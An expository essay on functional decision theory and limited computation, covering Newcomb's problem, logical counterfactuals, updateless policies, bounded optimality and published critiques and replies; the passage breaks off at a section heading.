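# Functional decision theory as a procedure for agents with limited computation

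## What functional decision theory asks, and what it means to run it

Decision theory studies how an agent, which may be a person, a program or an idealised reasoner, should choose between options when it cannot be sure how each will turn out. On the usual account, it should maximise expected utility. To do this, it weights the value of each possible outcome by how probable that outcome is under a given option, adds up the results, and takes the option with the highest total. Decision theorists disagree about which probabilities to use. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent chooses the act whose causal effects are best. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), it chooses the act that would be the best news to learn it had done. Under functional decision theory (FDT), it considers its own decision procedure, meaning the steps by which it turns beliefs and goals into a choice, and picks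 the output of that procedure that would lead to the best outcome.

For most everyday choices the three rules agree. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) trace the disagreements to cases where something correlates with the agent's act without being caused by it, especially when somebody has predicted the act. FDT is therefore largely a theory about predictors, copies and opponents who reason about one another. Following it also takes a lot of computation, because the agent has to work out every place where its procedure runs or where someone predicts it, and no real agent can finish that work.

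### Newcomb's problem

The standard test case is a story that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor filled the boxes earlier and has since left. It put the million in box B only if it predicted that the agent would leave box A. Its past predictions in such cases were right 99 per cent of the time. The agent may take box B alone or both boxes.

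An agent following CDT reasons that box B is already full or empty and that nothing it does now can change the contents. Either way, both boxes together hold $1,000 more than box B alone, so it takes both. The predictor can follow this reasoning too, so the agent usually finds box B empty. An agent following EDT asks which choice it would rather learn it had made. It would rather learn that it had taken only box B, because people who do so nearly always find the million, so it takes only box B.

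The FDT agent also takes one box, but for a different reason. It assumes the predictor has worked out what this same reasoning will conclude. If the reasoning concludes "one box", the predictor very probably forecast that and the million is there, whereas if it concludes "both", the box is very probably empty. The agent prefers the first outcome, so it concludes "one box".

A second story, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, separates FDT from EDT. In an imaginary world smoking is harmless, but a lesion in the arteries causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer. The EDT agent refrains, because smoking would be bad news about the lesion. CDT and FDT agents smoke. A lesion contains no model of the agent's reasoning, so a different conclusion would leave it where it was. (Some refined versions of EDT smoke too, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge.)

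Defenders of CDT usually reply that Newcomb's problem pays people for being irrational, and that one could as easily invent a predictor who rewards those who choose in alphabetical order. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that Newcomb's predictor responds only to the choice, however the agent arrived at it, so anyone can collect the million by predictably taking one box. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz is not persuaded. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), he argues that the choice of how to measure success already settles the dispute, because agents who take one box face better situations, while agents who take both do better in whatever situation they face. On the similar question of whether to pay a blackmailer, he concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

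### Two calculators

FDT has a wider notion than CDT of what depends on a choice. Yudkowsky and Soares explain it with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Anyone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure of the other, even if the two machines differ in design and no signal passes between them, because both displays depend on the same sum. This relation, in which two systems' behaviour matches because both compute the same function, is called subjunctive dependence. It also holds between an agent and a predictor with an accurate model of that agent. An imperfect model weakens the relation but does not remove it, just as an occasional fault in a calculator's circuitry would.

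When an FDT agent weighs an option, it models how the world would be if it chose that option. In this model, it changes everything that depends on the output of its decision procedure, whereas a CDT agent changes only what its act would cause. The FDT agent leaves coincidences alone. For example, a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo might both happen to be pink. If the buyer in Paris had picked a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.

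FDT requires asking what would happen if a fixed procedure gave a different output. But the procedure has only one output for a given input, just as 6288 + 1048 has only one answer, so asking this means supposing something mathematically false. Such a supposition is called a logical counterfactual. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason from logical counterfactuals, and they call this the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT.

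In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), William MacAskill doubts that "the same function" has a definite meaning. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. It computes a different function if the sign means "negative" in that country, but the same function in another notation if the sign means "positive", and the hardware doesn't determine which. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026), an Alignment Forum post, replies that an agent doesn't need to settle this. A simple relabelling turns one machine's outputs into the other's, which is enough for the agent to infer one display from the other.

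The reply handles the calculators well enough, but MacAskill has a harder case, in which the predictor bases its predictions on nationality. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, the predictor can beat chance without running anything like the agent's procedure. The 2026 post accepts that its version of an FDT agent then takes both boxes. MacAskill thinks this loses much of the theory's appeal, since the intuition for taking one box never seemed to depend on the predictor's method.

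### Acts, policies and updateless choice

In Newcomb's problem the agent chooses before it sees anything that depends on the forecast, but in Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem it chooses afterwards. A hitchhiker is dying in the desert when a driver offers a ride to the city in exchange for $1,000, payable from a cash machine on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the bargain but detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy. For the hitchhiker, death would be as bad as losing $1,000,000. Once hitchhikers are safe in the city, the act of paying only loses them $1,000, so those following CDT or EDT keep the money. They know beforehand that they will keep it, so they cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them in the desert.

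A policy is a rule that assigns a choice to every observation the agent might make, for example "if I reach the city, I pay". Suppose the driver misjudges 1 per cent of promises, whether honest or dishonest. In the desert, a hitchhiker with that policy expects to lose about $11,000, which combines the fare, paid nearly every time, with a 1 per cent chance of death. A hitchhiker who would keep the money expects to lose $990,000. An updateless agent chooses the policy that looked best before certain information arrived and keeps to it afterwards, so it pays at the cash machine even though it already knows it is safe.

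An updateless agent still uses its observations to choose an action, but they don't change the standpoint from which it compares policies. The word "updateless" wrongly suggests that the agent ignores what it learns. MacAskill gives the example of someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, has since tasted both kinds, and now prefers hummus. Surely this person should not order avocado because of an earlier opinion. In a reply beneath MacAskill's post, the researcher Abram Demski points out that even by the earlier opinion, the best policy was "take whichever I turn out to like". Soares and Fallenstein (2015) argue more generally in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that an agent that selects policies can always imitate one that responds to each observation as it comes, but not vice versa.

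MacAskill's strongest counterexample is Bomb, in which an agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, while Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb in Left because it forecast that the agent would take Right, and left a note saying so. An FDT agent takes Left and burns to death, because with a policy of taking Left there is almost always no bomb and the agent saves $100. MacAskill argues that this violates a minimal requirement on any decision theory, that an agent certain of each option's outcome should take the better option. Demski replies that the problem as stated includes the other possible outcomes and their probabilities, and that taking Left is the best policy given those probabilities. Whether one finds FDT acceptable depends largely on whether one thinks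 the choice should be evaluated from the moment the agent reads the note or from some earlier moment.

Selecting policies can also take a lot of computation. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes an algorithm that computes the expected utility of every policy, meaning every possible mapping from inputs to outputs, then stores the best one and looks up the answer when an input arrives. The number of policies grows quickly with the number of possible inputs, so an agent with two possible outputs and thirty possible inputs already has more than a billion policies to compare.

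FDT developed from two earlier decision theories. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), began discussing a timeless decision theory in 2009. His *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) represents the decision-maker as a computation whose output may appear in several places. In August 2009 Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* proposed an agent that chooses the output of its own program without explicitly updating its probabilities, which became known as updateless decision theory. Dai left the hardest step, working out what follows from each possible output, to an unspecified "mathematical intuition subroutine". The 2017 paper by Yudkowsky and Soares introduced FDT as an umbrella for this family of theories. *New paper* (2017), MIRI's announcement of related work, describes FDT as a successor to the timeless theory, which had made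 the mistake of conditioning on observations, and as a generalisation of Dai's. Yudkowsky and Soares state their main equation for acts to keep it simple, but say in their notes that they prefer the version that selects policies, and that the difference matters only in certain problems with several agents.

### A standard for judging choices, or a procedure to run

MacAskill's most useful objection is that Yudkowsky and Soares compare FDT with CDT and EDT as if the three were competing answers to one question. A decision theory can be a standard for judging choices, however the agent arrived at them, or a procedure that an agent carries out in order to choose. MacAskill reads CDT and EDT as standards for judging acts, but finds that Yudkowsky and Soares mostly defend FDT as the best procedure to have. In chess, checkmate is the standard that settles who has won, but a player who consults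 only that standard at every move will play badly. Good players rely on rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early and valuing a rook above a bishop.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that the equation for a decision theory can be read as a constraint on an agent's probabilities, as advice on how to build hypotheticals, or as an algorithm for a person or machine to follow step by step. An agent following the algorithm starts with a model of the world, modifies it once for each option, estimates the value of each modified model and takes the option with the highest estimate. They grant that the calculation is intractable with a realistic model. They study the ideal case anyway because they expect limited CDT, EDT and FDT agents to have much the same relative strengths and weaknesses as ideal ones.

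Soares and Fallenstein give that expectation some support. They write that an ideal decision process "could not be *run*, of course", but that someone who cannot say what the best decision is in theory is not ready to build heuristics for finding it in practice, and that heuristics that approximate a bad ideal inherit its faults. MacAskill draws the opposite conclusion. He observes that nobody follows CDT, EDT or FDT from moment to moment, and he is glad that he doesn't. In his view, the best procedure for a given agent will depend on the world it lives in and on its computational resources, and will look messier than any of the three theories. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, also treats theories as things to adopt. He scores each theory by how a population would fare if some intervention, such as education, made everyone follow it. Under certain assumptions,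 a new theory of his own scores highest.

The gap between standard and procedure is wider for FDT than for its rivals because FDT concerns the output of the procedure the agent is running. If that procedure is an approximation, a predictor who studies the agent forecasts what the approximation will do, including its mistakes. The ideal procedure may not run anywhere in the situation. An agent that approximates CDT may also misjudge what its acts will cause, but its approximation doesn't change those causal facts.

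The 2026 post on pragmatic FDT describes a version that an agent might actually run. The agent first computes the choice CDT would give, as a default. It then searches for processes in the world that match its own decision process, using ordinary means such as comparing code or testing a claimed predictor's record. For each candidate, it finds the best policy, allowing for the chance that the match is not real. If some policy beats the default, the agent adopts it; otherwise it makes the CDT choice. A limited agent may fail to find a match that exists, or find one but be unable to carry out the policy that takes advantage of it. The post accepts that agents with different abilities will therefore decide differently, even when they face the same problem and endorse the same ideal.

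### The best program for a given machine

Researchers studied limited reasoners long before FDT. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) observe that a perfectly rational agent, one that maximises expected utility at every instant, can exist only in trivial environments, because choosing takes computation and computation takes time. They reject two ways of relaxing this ideal. The first requires only that the agent eventually reach the answer that was right when it began to think. A chess program could meet this requirement and still take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long over a move. The second requires the agent to choose the best possible course of deliberation for each decision, but that choice itself takes computation and is often harder than the original problem.

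Russell and Subramanian's own proposal, bounded optimality, evaluates programs instead of acts. Let M be a machine, E a set of environments with a probability for each, and V(l, M, E) the expected utility of running program l on M in those environments. The bounded-optimal program is the one with the highest V among all the programs that M can run. V accounts for delay, since a program that loses on time by thinking too long has a lower V. For example, a computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold a huge but finite number of programs, so at least one of them has the best expected score in tournament chess, though Russell and Subramanian do not identify it.

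One of their examples shows how the best program can differ from the one that gives the best answers. An agent has three rules for choosing an action. The first takes two seconds and gives an action of quality 0.2, the second takes five seconds and gives 0.5, and the third takes seven seconds and gives 0.7. A deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds. Run alone, the third rule finishes in time with probability 0.3, for an average quality of 0.21. The second finishes half the time, for an average of 0.25. Running all three in order and acting on the best result available at the deadline also averages 0.25. The third rule, despite giving the best answers, is useful only if the agent knows it will have seven seconds.

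Two features of this approach matter for FDT. First, Russell and Subramanian leave the task of finding the best program to a designer who works outside the time limit. Second, the environment in their definitions responds only to what the agent does, so the framework as it stands cannot represent a predictor who inspects the program and fills a box before the program acts.

### Charging for computation

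*Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) also models limited computation, using a penalty. The agent chooses a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a program, and a penalty for the program's complexity is subtracted from the utility it achieves. Complexity may mean running time, memory, program size or the difficulty of thinking up the program.

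In their example, an agent is given a number and can either say whether it is prime or pass. It wins $1,000 for a right answer, loses $1,000 for a wrong one, and gets $1 for passing. If the number is large and the agent has no computer, passing is sensible. In the formal version, a correct answer earns 10, a pass earns 1, and any program that runs for more than about a million steps loses 10. A program that always answers correctly but always exceeds that limit therefore ends up with 0, less than a program that passes at once.

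For any given number, the best program is a single line that prints the correct answer, such as "prime". But even after seeing the number, the agent does not know which answer is correct. Halpern and colleagues therefore give the agent probabilities over how long each program will run and whether its answer will be right. Some of the possibilities that receive a probability are mathematically impossible, such as a state in which a composite number is prime. The model includes them because a limited agent can be wrong about arithmetic. These impossible states resemble the logical counterfactuals of FDT, but they describe what an agent believes before it has done a calculation, whereas FDT requires an account of what would follow if the agent's own procedure gave another output.

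The same framework accounts for some familiar human habits. Suppose an agent must guess the value of a hidden bit from a series of noisy signals, and reading each signal slightly lowers its utility. After a certain number of signals, the next would improve the guess too little to make up for that loss, so the agent stops reading and ignores whatever comes later. This is the best the agent can do, though it looks like a bias towards first impressions.

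### How a limited budget does harm

A computation budget is the number of steps, the time or the length of proof that an agent can use before it must choose. An agent with a budget can run only an approximation, a procedure that fits within the budget and is meant to choose roughly as the ideal rule would. The obvious harm is error, since the agent may misestimate a probability, overlook a predictor, or stop its search early and fall back on a worse rule. Such errors do more harm than usual among predictors. If an agent in Newcomb's problem regularly runs out of time before it notices that the prediction depends on its own reasoning, and so takes both boxes, a competent predictor will have foreseen this and left box B empty.

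The other harm comes from people who know the agent's computation budget. In the guessing problem of Halpern and colleagues, the signals arrive at random. If an interested party controls their order and knows roughly where the agent stops reading, that party can place the evidence that favours it first. An opponent might also pose a question slightly too hard to answer in the available time, or announce a fixed choice while the agent is still thinking. Such an announcement starts a commitment race, in which each party gains by fixing its choice before it learns what the others have fixed.

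Computational limits do not always hurt agents, even when everyone knows about them. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem of Abraham Neyman on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting in any single round although both would be better off cooperating. When the number of rounds is fixed, players with unlimited computing power defect throughout in equilibrium. If both players are simple machines whose memory is small enough relative to the number of rounds, an equilibrium exists in which they mostly cooperate. An agent is in a weaker position when its opponent can compute more than it can. It can run the best program its machine allows and still lose to an opponent who knows when that program has to stop.

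## Newcomb's problem: the full calculation and its missing parts

Once an FDT agent has a model of Newcomb's problem, the full calculation takes two lines. Getting the model is much harder, and much of the dispute about FDT is over whether anyone could specify the right model, even in principle.

### The three equations

CDT, EDT and FDT all tell the agent to maximise expected utility, and disagree about how to work out what would happen if it took a given act. Yudkowsky and Soares number their equations for the three theories 2, 3 and 4. Equation 2, for EDT, amounts to this:

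EDT(P, x) = the act a in A with the highest E(V | OBS = x, ACT = a)

P is the agent's probability distribution, which contains all its beliefs about the world. The agent has observed x, A is the set of acts open to it, and a is one of those acts. The variables OBS and ACT represent the observation and the act in the model. V is the utility of the outcome, and E is its expected value given whatever follows the bar. To evaluate a, an EDT agent supposes it has learned that it did a, updates its beliefs as it would on any other evidence, and calculates the utility it expects. It ignores any act to which it gives probability zero, because it cannot condition its beliefs on such an act.

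Equation 3, for CDT, has two new ingredients:

CDT(P, G, x) = the act a in A with the highest E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

G is a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. The "do" operation, introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets ACT directly to a, recalculates every variable that can be reached by following arrows from ACT, and leaves the rest unchanged. In Newcomb's problem no arrow leads from the act to the contents of box B, so the contents stay the same.

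Equation 4, for FDT, uses the same operation on a different variable:

FDT(P, G, x) = the act a in A with the highest E(V | do("FDT(P, G, x)" = a))

The expression in quotation marks (underlined in the original) names a variable in the agent's model. This variable represents the output of the agent's own decision procedure. The graph G now has to include logical dependence as well as causation. When the agent sets the variable to "one box", the change travels along the arrows to both its act and the predictor's forecast, because both depend on the procedure's output.

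CDT and FDT also use observations differently. A CDT agent that sees x discards every possibility in which it would have seen something else. An FDT agent keeps those possibilities and uses x to decide which variable to set. If it sees a full box, for instance, it sets "my output on seeing a full box" instead of "my output on seeing an empty box".

The three equations give the same answer whenever everything that correlates with the act is an effect of the act. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the graphs are a convenience. Their argument that CDT takes both boxes requires only that the act and the forecast be causally independent, however one represents that.

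### The sums

Suppose, as before, that the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. The FDT agent first sets its output to "one box". In this hypothetical it takes one box, and the predictor very probably foresaw that and filled it:

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

It then sets its output to "both boxes". Box B is now full only if the predictor made a mistake:

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

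The first figure is higher, so the agent takes one box. An EDT agent compares the same two figures and makes the same choice. (Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly print $999,000 for the EDT agent's first figure, but give the correct $990,000 for the FDT agent.) But an EDT agent already certain that it will take both boxes cannot evaluate taking one, so it takes both, and its choice depends on what it expected to choose. The FDT agent's two sums don't involve any prior belief about its own act.

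The CDT agent can choose without knowing how good the predictor is. Let p be the probability it assigns to box B being full. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × p, and taking both is worth $1,000,000 × p + $1,000. If p is 0.01, the comparison is $10,000 against $11,000. If p is 0.99, it is $990,000 against $991,000. Taking both boxes is worth exactly $1,000 more for any p. An agent that understands this argument, and knows that the predictor understands it, will also conclude that p is low and that it is about to receive $1,000.

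The FDT agent would still take one box if the predictor were much less accurate. If the predictor is right with probability q, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × q, while taking both is worth $1,000,000 × (1 − q) + $1,000. Taking one box is better when q exceeds 50.05 per cent, so a limited agent can badly misjudge the predictor's accuracy and still choose as the ideal agent would. But if the agent overlooks the dependence, so that its graph has no arrow from its output to the forecast, both hypotheticals contain the same p, and the FDT equation gives the CDT answer, which is to take both boxes.

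A variant by Gary Drescher makes both boxes transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if it forecasts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 behind. Suppose the agent sees both boxes full. CDT and EDT agents compare $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and take both boxes. The FDT agent sets its output on seeing a full box B to each option in turn and compares the expected payoffs. If the output is "one box", it expects to get the million 99 per cent of the time and, in the remaining 1 per cent, to find box B empty and take the $1,000 from the other box, for an expected total of $990,010. If the output is "both boxes", the expected total is $11,000, because box B would almost always have been empty. The FDT agent therefore takes only box B, even though it can see that both boxes are full.

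### Naming an output before knowing it

The agent can compute FDT(P, G, x) using a model that already includes FDT(P, G, x) as a variable, because the model only has to contain a name for the output, not its value. Equation 4 is therefore not circular, although it looks that way. The agent substitutes each option for the unknown value, estimates what would follow, and outputs the option that does best. Similarly, someone filling in a tax form can work out what they would owe if the figure in a certain box were 5,000, without yet knowing the right figure.

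The name also has to pick out the agent's procedure exactly, including the model in which the name appears, and a description that contains itself sounds as though it would go on for ever. The logician Stephen Kleene showed in 1938 that it need not, in a result known as the second recursion theorem. Programmers call the technique quining, and use it to write programs that print their own text. It works in English too:

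Write these words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write these words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who applies the instruction to the words in quotation marks gets back the whole line. The line contains a full description of itself because it includes one copy of the text and a rule for making the other. A decision procedure can contain an accurate description of itself in the same way.

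This way of choosing also answers the common objection that an FDT agent should take both boxes if it expects box B to be full. An agent that understands its own theory is almost certain that it will take one box, and is therefore about 99 per cent certain that box B is full. But it doesn't use that belief when it evaluates taking both boxes. It supposes instead that its procedure outputs "both boxes", in which case the predictor would probably have left box B empty.

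Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant in which the agent asks what would happen if it used a different procedure. This variant still requires the impossible supposition, even though the agent could have used a different procedure. The predictor has studied the procedure the agent actually uses, so for the forecast to match the choice, the agent would have to imagine predictors who forecast as if that procedure behaved like the substitute.

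### What the agent must already have

The equation takes P and G as inputs. P has to include variables for the outputs of mathematical functions, such as one for 6288 + 1048 with most of its probability on 7336. Ordinary probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so an agent that is still working something out needs a different theory to represent its uncertainty.

G is a bigger problem. Pearl worked out how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for logical dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT, and they aren't sure that Pearl's framework can be extended to logical dependence. They had also considered an operation called "true", which would update the agent's beliefs to represent a world in which a given mathematical statement held. They didn't know how to define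 it, so they relied instead on a graph that somebody supplies.

In their examples, FDT's proponents supply the graph themselves. The choice of graph matters, as a comparison with the smoking lesion shows. In this imaginary case, a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper noticed that the problem has the same structure as Newcomb's. If we rename "predisposition" to "lesion" and "prediction" to "cancer", the same table of probabilities describes both. EDT and CDT agents can reuse their models from one problem in the other, but an FDT agent can't, because its graph for Newcomb's problem has an arrow from its output to the prediction, while its graph for the lesion has no arrow from its output to the cancer. FDT's famous verdict, taking one box and also smoking, depends on this difference, and which graph is right can't be determined from the probabilities.

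The last difficulty is finding the act with the highest value. The models in the examples contain only a few variables and two acts. A realistic model would have a variable for each of the agent's beliefs, which makes all three equations intractable. Yudkowsky and Soares give one reason to expect limited agents to keep the relative strengths and weaknesses of ideal ones: an agent approximating EDT will behave differently from one approximating CDT, even if both are imperfect.

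That is true, but it shows only that the approximations will differ. It does not show whether they will keep the same order of merit, which the argument also requires. An FDT agent whose graph lacks the arrow to the prediction takes both boxes and does as badly as a CDT agent. One whose graph has a mistaken arrow to the cancer gives up smoking and does as badly as an EDT agent. FDT's advantage over the other two comes from drawing the right arrows, so an approximation keeps that advantage only to the extent that it can find them. An agent approximating CDT also needs a graph, but it has Pearl's methods to help build one.

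### Supposing that a procedure gave another output

The gap in the graph is also the main target of FDT's critics. Schwarz refereed the paper for a philosophy journal, and one of his complaints was that it hardly explains how probabilities should change when the agent supposes a mathematical falsehood. Mathematicians suppose falsehoods, usually to refute them. For example, they suppose that there is a largest prime, derive a contradiction, and conclude that there isn't one. In such arguments, anything derivable from the supposition counts as what would be true, and anything can be derived from a mathematical falsehood. So if FDT in fact outputs "one box", then on the supposition that it outputs "both boxes", the second box would be empty, but it would also contain a million and, Schwarz adds, a round square.

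An FDT agent has to stop short of this. Schwarz doubts that its revised beliefs would still be probabilities, because it would presumably remain certain of elementary arithmetic while supposing something that arithmetic rules out. He also asks whether supposing a different output in this problem would change the agent's output in a quite different one. If so, the agent might choose an option here because of the benefits of some other option in a situation it isn't in.

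*Contaminated Worlds Theory*, a blog post, illustrates the ambiguity of such a supposition with five readings of "6288 + 1048 is not 7336". On the most literal one, subtracting equal amounts from both sides implies that no number is equal to itself. On another, addition has a single exception, for this pair of numbers, so 1 + 6288 + 1047 is still 7336 and the order of addition matters. The plus sign might mean some other operation, such as subtraction. The numeral 1048 might refer to a different number, with arithmetic unaffected, or the two sides of the equation might use different bases. The supposition that FDT recommends two boxes is ambiguous in the same way. FDT might have one exception for Newcomb's problem, in which case the agent would act as usual everywhere else. It might use a different method throughout, in which case we could safely assume very little about the agent's behaviour.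 Or the name "FDT" might belong to some other theory.

The same post suggests a solution, which its author considers speculative. Any hypothetical in which the agent supposes a false output contains a hidden contradiction, so one could in theory detect and discard those hypotheticals, and whichever option remained would be what FDT really recommends. This is not much help to an agent with a computation budget, because a contradiction may take longer to find than the agent has, and failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. The solution also seems backwards, because FDT was supposed to reach its recommendation by comparing the options, and here the agent discards all but one before it compares anything.

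Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, argues that the supposition doesn't have to be impossible. An agent could suppose that the particular function it runs gave a different output, which is impossible. Or it could suppose that *whatever procedure it runs* gave a different output, which is possible because it might have run a different procedure. Kocurek thinks the second supposition is enough to get one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the lesion case. Schwarz had similarly asked why the agent doesn't simply suppose that it is the kind of agent who chooses a given option. The two suppositions are equivalent only if the agent is certain which procedure it runs, and would remain certain whatever that procedure recommended. Very few people meet this condition, but an artificial agent that can read its own source code might, and Kocurek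 notes that researchers developed FDT with such agents in mind.

Kocurek supports CDT rather than FDT, but he thinks the impossible kind of supposition is manageable too. On his account, an agent that supposes something impossible is reinterpreting the words it uses to state the supposition. A theorist can describe those reinterpretations in ordinary logic, and the agent's beliefs, described in this way, still obey the laws of probability. This answers Schwarz's worry about incoherence, but it doesn't specify which of the many possible reinterpretations the agent should use. FDT's defenders haven't settled that either. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which sets out the theory, Levinstein and Soares (2020) concede that FDT needs a more developed account of impossible suppositions to succeed, in a line that Kocurek quotes.

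Limited computation gives an agent a further reason to be uncertain. An agent can know all of its own code and still not know its output, because the code hasn't finished running. Until it finishes, the agent can assign a probability to each possible output. Logical induction, a technique for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims not yet proved or refuted, provides a principled way to do this. But the hypotheticals that researchers have so far been able to build with it work by conditioning, as EDT does. They describe what the agent should expect on learning that its output is "one box", which is not always what would result from that output.

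### Why correlation cannot fill the gap

In 2026 the blogger Bentham's Bulldog renewed the criticism in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. His main objection concerns predictors that are good but run a different algorithm from the agent's. If the agent's algorithm in fact outputs "one box", he thinks there is no fact about whether the predictor's algorithm would also have given a different answer in the impossible world where the agent's algorithm outputs "both boxes". He concludes that FDT gives no verdict even in Newcomb's problem unless the predictor runs an exact simulation of the agent.

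Bentham's Bulldog argues that FDT becomes a version of EDT if it uses ordinary conditional probabilities to work out what the predictor would have forecast if the agent's algorithm output "both boxes". Suppose the predictor tests for a gene that is correlated with taking both boxes. Learning that one's algorithm outputs "one box" is good evidence that one lacks the gene, so an agent using these probabilities would take one box. FDT is supposed to recommend taking both, because the gene doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning.

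He then considers a repair. The agent could use probabilities only for the outputs of other algorithms, which would exclude genes and lesions because they aren't algorithms. But suppose a program checks whether a person has the lesion and, if so, damages their health and makes them more likely to smoke. The lesion now causes the illness through an algorithm. The repaired agent finds that its own output is evidence about the program's output, and stops smoking. Its defenders need a measure of how one algorithm's output bears on another's that doesn't reduce to how often the two agree, and he doubts that one exists.

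This objection is the hardest to answer with FDT as written. An exact copy is an easier case, because Yudkowsky and Soares can fairly say that an agent should expect an exact simulation of itself to do what it does. But a predictor with a 99 per cent record is presumably less than an exact simulation, and in their graph they simply assume that its forecast follows the agent's output 99 per cent of the time. They argue that workable heuristics must exist, since people notice when somebody is predicting them and think sensibly about what follows. That seems right about people, but it doesn't give the theory a rule for such cases. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a reply to Bentham's Bulldog, defends FDT's verdicts on particular cases but leaves the question of logical counterfactuals open.

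FDT's supporters sometimes answer that CDT has the same problem. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, a CDT agent imagines its act changing while its decision function stays the same, which is like imagining a working calculator that shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048. Schwarz, whom Bentham's Bulldog quotes, rejects the comparison. When a CDT agent considers taking one box, it can also imagine that its decision function outputs "one box." It holds the contents of the box fixed, which may mean imagining that the predictor made an unlikely mistake, but such a mistake is possible.

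### The same algorithm, and the point where the advice changes

Even an exact simulation raises the question of what makes it a simulation of this agent. MacAskill used his example of a foreign calculator with reversed minus signs to argue that no physical fact settles this. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* he adds that a philosophical account of computation would probably make the problem worse. On most such accounts, a process runs an algorithm if some mapping connects the two, so a single process runs very many algorithms at once. Some part of the United States economy might happen to match the agent's decision procedure, and the agent would then have to suppose that the economy changes along with its choice of boxes.

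MacAskill also argues that FDT's advice must change abruptly at an arbitrary point. He imagines a physical process S that tends to make people take one box and also, by a separate route, puts money in the box. FDT treats the choice and the money as separate effects of S and recommends taking both boxes. He then adds an observer to the second route, who looks at S, sees that it will make the person take one box, and puts the money in. FDT's supporters would presumably now recommend one box, because someone is making a prediction. But the observer can be made more sophisticated in small steps, from something that barely understands what it is doing to a full predictor. At some step, a tiny physical change in the process must reverse FDT's recommendation, and MacAskill finds it very implausible that such a small change could affect what it is rational to do. Until someone explains which dependencies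 count, he regards FDT as more a promise of a theory than a finished one.

### Guessing the ideal answer

All of this concerns what an ideal FDT agent would do. A limited agent needs a procedure it can run, which discussions of FDT seldom provide. People usually apply the theory to a puzzle by imagining a reasoner with unlimited computation and guessing what it would output. For Newcomb's problem the guess is easy and everyone makes the same one. In a harder case two people may guess differently, and without a specified procedure neither can point to a step where the other went wrong. An opponent with a definite procedure can also exploit someone who only acts out a theory's conclusions. And if some agents run good approximations of FDT while others run poor ones, each needs a way to tell what the others run, which a list of ideal verdicts doesn't provide.

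Pragmatic FDT, which departs from the CDT choice only when a match with the agent's own decision process makes some other policy better, goes some way towards filling this gap. The important part is the test for a match, which makes no mention of what would be true in an impossible world. Let f be the agent's decision function and g some process elsewhere. They match if there is a reversible relabelling, φ, such that

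g = φ ∘ f ∘ φ<sup>−1</sup>

The formula, read from right to left, means that translating g's input into the agent's terms, running f on it and translating the result back gives exactly what g would have produced. The relabelling doesn't need to cover every input. For example, two thermostats may have no circuitry in common and still match in one respect, that both switch the heating on when a room gets cold. Once the agent has found a match, it assumes that if it adopts a new f, g changes according to the formula.

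The agent finds matches with methods that engineers and scientists already use. The easiest case is an exact copy or a faithful simulation. The same code on two machines also matches, barring hardware faults and differences in timing. Two sorting programs that use different methods match because they return the same sorted list. If the agent can't look inside one of the processes it is comparing, it can test both on many inputs and look for one where their outputs differ. The agent can also check a claimed predictor's record and run randomised trials, in case the predictions rely on something like a gene.

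MacAskill's worry about the economy is then much weaker. There may be a mapping between a person's deliberations and the economy, but nobody knows how to construct one that the person could use, and a mapping that the agent can't use doesn't affect its choice. The agent in this theory needs a mapping it can build, test and benefit from, and it doesn't need to determine whether the two processes are "really" the same algorithm.

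The agent also allows for being wrong about a match. Suppose it assigns probability r to the predictor's forecast matching its own procedure with 99 per cent accuracy, and that if the match isn't real, box B has a 1 per cent chance of being full whatever the agent does. The default of taking both boxes is worth $11,000 in either case. Taking one box is worth $990,000 if the match is real and $10,000 if it isn't, which averages $10,000 + $980,000 × r. Taking one box is therefore better when r is above roughly one in a thousand.

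The rule can go wrong, however, if the agent instead starts out 99 per cent sure that box B is full, perhaps because it knows that agents like itself take one box. The default is then worth $991,000 under CDT. No match can give a higher value, so the agent takes both boxes. To avoid this, it has to evaluate the default, too, on the assumption that the match is real, which restores the original comparison of $990,000 with $11,000.

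### A range of predictors

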